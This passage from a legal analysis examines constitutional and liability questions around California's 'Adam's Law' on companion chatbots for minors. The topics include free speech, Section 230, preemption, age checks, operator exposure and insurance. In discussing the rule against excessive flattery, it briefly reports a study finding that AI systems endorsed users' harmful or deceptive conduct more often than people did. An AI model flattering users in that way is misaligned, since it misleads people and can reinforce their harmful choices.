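A company could challenge Adam's Law before anyone enforces it, or wait and raise the First Amendment as a defence when a prosecutor or family sues. Trade groups usually sue early and ask a federal judge to block an entire law. *Moody* made that harder by requiring challengers to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. To do this, they must go through the law's duties and the companies they cover.

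The trade group NetChoice has had mixed results challenging California's child-safety laws under this test. The Senate Judiciary Committee reports that in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, rejected the group's argument that the whole Age-Appropriate Design Code Act was an unconstitutional restriction on content. The group has had more success against individual provisions, including some that the courts found too vague.

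An early federal injunction against the law might not protect companies from lawsuits by families. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal judge's injunction generally cannot go further than the plaintiffs need, so an order won by a trade group may cover only its members. Trade groups normally sue the Attorney General, and an order against that office does not bind a child who later sues an operator in state court. The operator would have to raise its free-speech defence again in the state court, where the judge could disagree with the federal one.

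### The fourteen forbidden outputs

The rules in paragraph 5 are the most exposed to a free speech challenge because they single out replies by their content. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which means the state must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court used this test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, finding that the state had not proved that the games caused harm.

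California could defend some entries more easily than others. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity or child sexual abuse material. It gives only limited protection to commercial speech, such as a sales pitch, so the rules on advertising and on purchases to keep a relationship with a chatbot going are also fairly easy to defend.

Courts have ruled both ways on punishing speech that encourages suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a teenager who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, while allowing the state to punish people who assist one. California has a better argument than Minnesota did because its rule protects only children, concerns a company's product and requires only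 reasonable measures.

The ban on chatbots claiming to be human is also defensible, because the claim is false and could persuade a child to trust a product. The ban on claiming to be conscious is a little harder to defend, because an operator could argue that the state is taking a side in a philosophical debate. The state could reply that the rule only stops a chatbot from claiming to be conscious and still lets it discuss machine consciousness with a child.

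Fiction raises a stronger objection. If a 15-year-old writes a play with a chatbot and asks it to speak as a frightened sailor, the sailor will claim to be human and to have feelings. *Brown* protects fiction for children. The state should therefore read the rule as covering claims the chatbot makes about itself, not lines it writes for a character. That reading is harder to apply on an app such as Character.AI, where the child sees the character and the chatbot as the same thing.

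The ban on excessive flattery is the hardest entry to defend because it restricts opinions in vague terms. A chatbot that calls a child's first poem wonderful might be breaking the rule or just giving ordinary encouragement. Courts dislike vague limits on speech because companies respond by blocking more speech than the law requires.

California could argue that the rule targets a method of keeping children online, and could cite a 2026 study in *Science* that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses. The researchers found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. After a single flattering conversation, users were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. This is useful evidence that flattery can do harm, but as the committee describes it, the study was not specifically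 about children. It also measured agreement with bad behaviour, which is narrower than praise, so the evidence would better fit a rule against praising dangerous conduct.

The same committee defended the bill's content rules by calling the forbidden replies "abhorrent" and saying that an adult who made them to a child would probably face liability. That is true of sexual messages or encouragement to self-harm. Legislators later added rules against too much praise and against claiming to understand a child especially well, and the committee's argument plainly does not cover those replies.

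### Notices, safety policies and risk assessments

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A notice that a child is talking to an AI system easily meets that description, as does a referral to a crisis line.

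The Senate Judiciary Committee reached a similar conclusion about the notices in April 2026, calling them minimal impositions that served a compelling interest in protecting children. It also approved of the advertising limits, partly because an advertisement inside a conversation can feel like a friend's recommendation. Its free-speech analysis covered only the notices and advertising, not the forbidden outputs or time limits.

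The duty to assess risks is more vulnerable. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act that required businesses to report on the risk that children would see harmful content, and to reduce it. The court objected that the state was making private companies judge which speech was harmful and then limit it. An operator would raise the same objection to section 21812(a), which requires a company to assess psychological harm to children and reduce the risks it finds.

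California has two good answers. The earlier law made websites assess other people's speech, while Adam's Law makes an operator test its own product. Assessing some of the listed harms, such as financial loss and invasions of privacy, also need not involve judging ideas. The state's position is weaker when the supposed harm comes entirely from a chatbot's opinions, for instance if a parent thinks its views on religion are distressing.

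An operator must also publish a child safety policy and a summary of each audit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled controversial categories such as hate speech. A safety policy is easier to defend if it only describes how a product works. An operator could still object that having to explain how it prevents "covered harms" implies that its chatbot causes them.

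### Time limits, notifications and memory

The default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day apply whatever the chatbot and child discuss. That should help California, because courts judge rules that do not depend on content under an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the state must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

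But an operator would argue that the limit stops a child from receiving lawful information. In early 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent agreed to more. A limit may therefore be unconstitutional even if a parent can lift it. Operators could also repeat TechNet's objection about schoolwork and argue that the limit achieves little because a child can move to a competitor's chatbot.

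California would respond that a chatbot poses a different risk because it always replies, so the conversation has no natural end. A child who reaches the limit can still talk to friends, take part in public debate and look up the same facts elsewhere. The state would need evidence that long sessions harm children and that an hour is a sensible limit. The allegations about Sewell's and Adam Raine's heavy use illustrate the danger, but they do not show where the limit should be. A court could plausibly decide this either way.

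The ban on notifications by default faces an unfavourable precedent. In December 2024 a federal judge in San Jose blocked California's restrictions on sending children social media notifications at night and during school hours. He reasoned that other apps could still interrupt children, so the rule restricted speech for little benefit. Adam's Law goes further by turning off companion chatbots' notifications all day by default. The state could argue that a message from a simulated friend differs from a sports score because it may make a child feel guilty for staying away. That argument would be stronger if the rule covered only messages likely to cause such guilt, though a court might then treat it as a restriction on content.

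The memory setting is safer from a free-speech challenge because it controls how a product uses stored information and leaves the chatbot free to discuss any subject. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit blocked a default that hid the number of "likes" on posts shown to children, but it did so because that rule concealed particular information.

### Age assurance after Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

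In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. It applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from children, and the burden on adults was incidental to that aim. The decision helps California but does not settle the question. Children have a right to most of what a companion chatbot writes, so an operator would argue that the reasoning in *Paxton* does not apply.

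The state could point out that Adam's Law imposes a lighter burden. The device's age signal requires no identity card, and an adult mistaken for a child can still use the chatbot, but for less time and without memory. The burden is heavier in a web browser, where the operator may need a face scan or identification. An operator can also avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children.

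Courts may decide this issue first in a case about California's 2024 social media law, whose age-checking standard Adam's Law uses for browser users. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit found it too early to rule on those checks because the Attorney General had not yet written the regulations. NetChoice can renew its challenge once they are final. If NetChoice won, operators under Adam's Law would lose their main alternative to the device signal. They could still use the signal where there is one and apply the protections to all users without one.

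### Section 230 and who wrote the reply

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A social media company is therefore usually not liable for a defamatory post by a user. The company loses this protection for content that it was even partly responsible for creating. States cannot impose liability that conflicts with the section.

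A chatbot company would have a weak defence under Section 230 if it argued that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a user's request. The model writes sentences that often appear nowhere in its training data, and the company decides how to train it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes content unlawful. If a chatbot writes the words that encourage a child to self-harm, no other author supplied them. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote the section, have taken the same view.

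The company has a better argument when its chatbot repeats someone else's words. If the chatbot quotes a web page exactly, the page's author provided the information. User-made characters are a mixed case. On Character.AI, a user can write a character's name, description and personality. The company could blame that user for a cruel greeting the user wrote and it displayed unchanged, but it would have more trouble blaming the user for the replies that follow. According to Conway's order, Garcia alleged that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

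The company's two federal defences can also conflict. If it claims the replies as its own protected expression, it can hardly argue that someone else provided them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's video recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. A chatbot company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did.

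Many duties in Adam's Law would still apply even if a court accepted the Section 230 defence for some of a chatbot's replies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. Their claim concerned the company's design, not a user's message. Failing to end a session after an hour is likewise a fault in the operator's own product.

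### The executive order and Congress

In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump criticised state AI laws as a burden on the industry, but the order cannot cancel Adam's Law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a valid federal rule, such as a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and not just a president's instruction to federal agencies.

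The order could still cause trouble for California. It created a team in the US Department of Justice to sue states over their AI laws, and directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that force AI systems to alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. That theory has little force against most of Adam's Law, since a chatbot becomes more truthful when it stops pretending to be human.

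The Justice Department would need a legal basis to sue. An argument that California is regulating business in other states would probably fail, because Adam's Law treats Californian and out-of-state operators alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers elsewhere raise pigs whose meat is sold in the state. The department could also make the same free-speech arguments as the companies.

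The order directs presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws, but tells them not to propose displacing lawful state protections for children. That exception applies to the proposed legislation and does not expressly stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, although such a suit would be hard to reconcile with it.

Only Congress could remove Adam's Law altogether, and it has not passed a general ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Narrower bills could have different effects. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government. That would give families another claim. The SAFE Bots Act, introduced in the House that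 December, combined lighter duties for chatbots used by minors with a clause displacing state laws on the same matters. If Congress enacted such a clause, operators would argue that it displaced California's notice and crisis rules, and courts would have to decide how many of the law's other duties it also displaced.

An existing federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, has a smaller effect, displacing inconsistent state rules on collecting data from children under 13. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that it does not displace state claims based on conduct that the Act itself forbids. An operator that sold a ten-year-old's chats without a parent's consent could therefore face claims under state law as well. Where California's data rules are stricter than the federal ones, the operator would have a stronger argument that they are inconsistent.

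### Section 21818

Section 21818 prevents courts from reading Adam's Law to require an operator to violate federal law. Suppose an 11-year-old discusses self-harm with a chatbot and the operator notifies a parent. Section 21812.5 requires the operator to keep the conversation for three years, but federal privacy rules let a parent of a child under 13 ask the operator to delete the child's data. If the federal rules required the operator to delete the conversation, section 21818 would let it do so without breaking California law.

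The section helps an operator less if it objects to a duty but could lawfully perform it. An operator that limits its chatbot's flattery violates no federal law, even if California had no power to require the limit. To challenge that duty, the operator would have to rely directly on the First Amendment. The section also does not override a federal statute that expressly displaces state rules.

### What would remain if part of the law fell

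Adam's Law has a severability clause, reproduced by GovBuddy, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part or application. California courts give such clauses considerable weight, but they also ask whether the remaining text makes sense and still works, and whether legislators would have passed it by itself.

| Part struck down | What should remain | Effect on liability |
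|---|---|---|
| Flattery rule | The other thirteen output rules | Families and prosecutors lose one ground for suing |
| All of paragraph 5 | Crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings and AI notices | A child can still sue, but not over a forbidden reply as such |
| Time limits | Memory and notification defaults | Families lose a violation that is easy to prove |
| Risk assessments | The duties in section 21812(d), the data limits and most of the audit | Prosecutors lose a way to reach dangers that the law does not list |

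Striking down the age assurance requirement in Section 21811 would be more disruptive, because most duties apply only to an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined pursuant to Section 21811". Operators could argue that nothing was left to trigger those duties. The state would reply that the Digital Age Assurance Act is a separate law, and that operators would still learn from its signal which users are children. A court could accept that answer to respect the severability clause, but it would have to read the definition of an operator generously.

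A court could also strike down the entire new chapter, though that is unlikely because its duties differ so much from one another. A separate section of Adam's Law deletes three rules for known minors from the earlier law, SB 243, and an operator could argue that the severability clause keeps that deletion in force. Children would then have fewer protections than if California had never passed Adam's Law. The better view is that the old rules would return, because legislators meant to replace them and would hardly have deleted them otherwise.

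## How exposure differs from one operator to another

If Adam's Law survives those challenges, an operator's exposure will depend mainly on whether it admits children and how many of them are in California. Four operators illustrate the range: OpenAI, which lets teenagers use ChatGPT; Character.AI, which has restricted them; Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude is for adults only; and a hypothetical start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

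| Operator | Duties under Adam's Law | Audits | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All | First due by January 1, 2029 | Penalties for faults that affect many teenagers; injury suits by heavy users |
| Character.AI | Age assurance and a published account of it, if its ban covers every companion chatbot it offers | None while that is so | Children who get past the ban |
| Anthropic | Age assurance and a published account of it | None | Children who get past the ban |
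| Start-up that admits children | All except audits | None before 2032 | The same claims as OpenAI, with less money to meet them |

### Services open to teenagers

OpenAI has the greatest exposure of the four operators because every duty applies to it and the maximum penalty rises with each Californian child affected.

It already offers some of the required protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes controls that let a parent link to a teenager's account, switch off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. From July 2027, memory must be off by default for users aged 13 to 15, so giving parents a switch will not be enough.

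OpenAI's figure of less than 15 minutes' use a day suggests that few teenagers would reach the two-hour limit. A fault in that limit might therefore affect few children and carry a modest penalty, but those children are the most likely to suffer serious harm and sue.

Other companies with chatbots open to minors are in a similar position. The committee reports that Meta offers parents daily time limits and that xAI's Grok has a PIN-locked children's mode. Because the law is about default settings, a mode that a parent must find and switch on does not satisfy it.

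### Character.AI's restrictions

When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, it said teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters. If those features cannot sustain a relationship with a child, they are not companion chatbots, and the company has only the duties of a service that bars children. But if a character in a story remembers a child and answers in a personal way for weeks, a prosecutor could argue that the company still admits children and owes them every duty in section 21812(d).

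If the company readmitted teenagers to open-ended chats after July 2027, those duties would begin at once. It is less clear that the company would have to assess the risks first, because the law requires an assessment for a new or materially changed chatbot and does not mention new groups of users. But the company would have to add parental controls and time limits, which would probably count as a material change.

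### Services that bar children

Claude probably meets the definition of a companion chatbot. If it does, Anthropic must meet the age assurance duty from January 1, 2027, publish an account of how it does so from July 1, and follow what remains of SB 243, including the suicide and self-harm protocol for adults. Forlini's report that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law is therefore only partly right.

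Requiring users to be 18 in the terms of service is not enough. Eichen and Leong note that the draft age-checking regulations reject such terms. In an app, the operator can request the device's age signal and turn away anyone in an age bracket under 18.

Operators have more difficulty establishing a user's age when the user comes through a web browser. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that considers the age-signal law unconstitutional, reported in July that legislators had dropped a plan to extend it to web browsing. The narrower bill became law on September 10, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). If a browser user's age is uncertain, OpenAI can provide its version for teenagers, but Anthropic has no such version, so it has to check the user's age or refuse access.

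Barring children still greatly reduces the risk. If 500 children get in because an operator carelessly ignored the signal, the maximum penalty under Adam's Law is $2.5 million. The age-signal law, as signed in 2025, has its own penalties, which Free Speech Coalition's *California AB 1043* puts at up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

### Start-ups

The audit exemption depends on an operator's gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and the text does not limit this to revenue from chatbots. A retailer with $600 million in sales and a small companion chatbot for teenagers would need an audit. The text does not mention affiliates, although SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, expressly counts their revenue. A large company could therefore put its chatbot in a small subsidiary and claim the exemption. A prosecutor would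 reply that the parent company also makes the chatbot available.

The law gives a growing company no grace period when it loses the exemption. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2029, the exemption ends on January 1, 2030, a year after the first audits are due for chatbots already on the market. The company should therefore commission an audit before its revenue passes that threshold.

The American Innovators Network told the Assembly privacy committee that annual risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. Legislators added the exemption and dropped the annual schedule. But an operator must now assess its chatbot before every substantial modification, so a start-up that changes its model every month could need more assessments than under the earlier draft. An operator may use one assessment for several comparable chatbots and may reuse a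 similar assessment it did for another law.

The penalty is multiplied by the number of children, so a small company would face a lower maximum. With 2,000 child users in California, it could owe up to $10 million for one negligent violation, though a judge could take its finances into account. Private damages depend on the child's injury rather than the company's size or finances, so a lawsuit over one badly hurt child could bankrupt a start-up.

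For many small operators, the cheapest option will be to bar children and offer the chatbot only as an app, where they can rely mostly on the device's signal to check users' ages. An operator that gives everyone the child protections avoids the age check, but must build those protections and impose time limits on paying adults.

### A child mistaken for an adult

Suppose a 14-year-old uses her mother's tablet. The device signals that its main user is over 18, so the chatbot gives the girl adult settings. She talks to it for five hours a night and harms herself. Whether she can sue under Adam's Law depends on how a court reads the definition of an operator.

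In GovBuddy's text, section 21810.5(j) limits most duties to "an operator who allows child users once age has been determined" under section 21811. The limit does not apply to the age assurance duty, the requirement that services that bar children publish a description, or the section on lawsuits.

If the chatbot is ChatGPT, the girl would argue that her account should have had the one-hour limit because OpenAI allows child users and the law defines a child as anyone under 18, whatever the operator believes. The law also does not repeat SB 243's condition that the operator know the user is a minor. OpenAI would reply that the duties begin only "once age has been determined", and that it determined her age by the method the law prescribes. OpenAI has the better argument if it followed the signal and had no good reason to doubt it, because otherwise an operator could owe damages for doing what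 section 21811 requires.

A service that bars children has a further defence. Section 21812 distinguishes operators that "prohibit" child users from those that "permit" them, and the duties a child can sue over apply only to operators that permit them. The girl could argue that a company permits any child it fails to keep out. She could also rely on the exception for the section on lawsuits, but it gives her limited help. Prosecutors need that exception to sue over age assurance, and she would still have to prove a breach of section 21812(d), which applies only to operators that permit child users.

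Her position is much stronger if the operator checked ages badly or not at all. If the signal put her age at 13 to 15 and an adults-only service let her stay, the service would have allowed a child user after determining her age, which is what the definition describes. An operator that never requested the signal would have to argue that it owed children nothing because it had determined nobody's age. A court should reject that argument because it would give the most careless operators the best defence. On the sounder reading, an operator may rely on its finding that a user is an adult only if it followed section 21811 in making that finding.

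An operator can also know a child's age without a correct signal from the device in use. Under the 2025 text of *AB 1043*, once an operator receives a signal, it counts as knowledge of the user's age however she reaches the application. If a girl's phone once identified her as 13 to 15, the operator could not treat her as an adult when she later used the same account in a browser.

What she tells the chatbot may matter too, because clear and convincing evidence of a different age overrides the signal. A birth date, a school year and months of eighth-grade homework might meet that standard. One mention of a maths test would not, because adults also take tests and write fiction about school. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. If an operator's software rated a supposed adult as very probably 14 and the operator did nothing, the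 rating would be useful evidence for her lawyer.

A prosecutor has a simpler case than the girl, because the age assurance duty applies to every operator. The prosecutor could seek penalties for each child whom the operator misclassified by ignoring the signal or trusting a typed birth date. An inaccurate public description of the age checks would be a separate violation, and falsely promising parents that children could not get in could support a deception claim. These claims would fail against an operator that followed the rules but misclassified a child because she used a borrowed tablet. The girl could still sue that operator for negligence, or under SB 243 if it had no suicide protocol.

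### When one company builds on another's model

Many chatbot apps run on a model that another company supplies. A start-up may design the characters, manage the accounts and collect the subscriptions, while each reply comes from the supplier's servers. The start-up is the operator because it makes the chatbot available to users, whereas the supplier only makes a model available to the start-up. The supplier usually has no accounts for children or parents, receives no age signal, and could not set a time limit or send a parent a notice.

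A family could argue that the supplier is also an operator, because the law does not limit a chatbot to one operator. That argument is weak against a company that only sells access to a bare model. It is much stronger if the supplier's own branded chatbot appears inside another company's product and users sign in with their supplier accounts.

A company that builds an app for minors on another company's model owes children every duty in section 21812(d), even if the supplier bars children from its own chatbot. Anthropic, for example, bars children from Claude but announced in 2024 that other companies could build its models into products for minors if they added safeguards.

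A supplier can still be liable under older law. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court said that a component's maker is liable if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. A supplier that helped tune a model for a romance app would be more exposed than one that sold standard access. AB 316 bars both the supplier and the app's operator from arguing that the AI system acted autonomously, but each can still argue that the other is at fault.

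The contract between the supplier and the builder may decide who finally pays. Suppliers' standard terms commonly make the builder responsible for legal compliance and require it to reimburse the supplier for claims about the app. That promise is worth little if the builder has no money. The supplier may also agree to reimburse the builder, but software contracts often cap such payments at a year's fees. If a start-up owed a child $300,000 and the cap was $40,000, the start-up would bear the other $260,000. The child is not a party to the contract and can collect from whichever company is liable.

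California also limits how much liability companies can shift to each other by contract. Section 2773 of the Civil Code voids a promise to cover someone for a future act if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. For example, a builder that deliberately left notifications on for children could not make its supplier pay the penalty.

### How law firms rate the exposure

Most published assessments of these laws come from firms that sell advice on complying with them. Crowell's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that SB 243 could cover many ordinary websites and expose companies to "significant damages", and advised companies to contact the firm to assess their exposure. The warning about coverage still applies to Adam's Law, which uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, but the warning about damages applies less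 because Adam's Law has no minimum award.

Gonzalez, who writes for Troutman's TCPAWorld site, is more measured. She calls the right to sue significant but "not unlimited", and thinks the main litigation risk is the award of lawyers' fees. The federal law on unwanted calls, her site's usual subject, shows how much fixed damages matter. It has produced so many class actions because it allows $500 for each unlawful call.

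WilmerHale describes "fluctuating litigation risk". Of the bills it surveyed from the session, only Adam's Law created a new private right of action, and in the same session legislators ended private suits under part of the state's wiretapping law. Eichen and Leong, at ZwillGen, expect age assurance to be among the most consequential duties. They also see some relief on cost, since Colorado's draft rules would accept largely the same age-checking methods. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* highlights compliance work such as documented risk assessments and settings that only a parent can change.

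The firms have good reason to call the exposure significant for an operator with many young users, mainly because of the public penalties. Their warnings about private suits deserve less weight, because the law limits which duties a child can sue over and which harms count. For a service that bars children and checks ages properly, the private claim adds very little to the risk it already faced under SB 243 and negligence law.

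### What insurance may not cover

An operator's insurer might not pay. General liability policies usually cover bodily injury, but in *Aim Insurance v. Culcasi* (1991) a California appeals court held that bodily injury does not include emotional distress without physical injury. An ordinary policy might therefore cover a child's self-harm but not a breakdown that left no physical injury.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI. An insurer may leave this exclusion out, with or without charging more, so two operators with similar chatbots could have very different insurance cover.

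Penalties are even harder to insure. California's Insurance Code forbids insurers to cover a company's wilful acts, which would rule out most penalties for intentional violations. Section 533.5 also forbids them to cover penalties that prosecutors win under the UCL, or the cost of defending those claims. The section does not mention Adam's Law, so an insurer could in principle cover a penalty for a negligent violation, although many policies exclude all fines and penalties. A prosecutor who adds a UCL claim can therefore increase the amount an operator must pay from its own funds.
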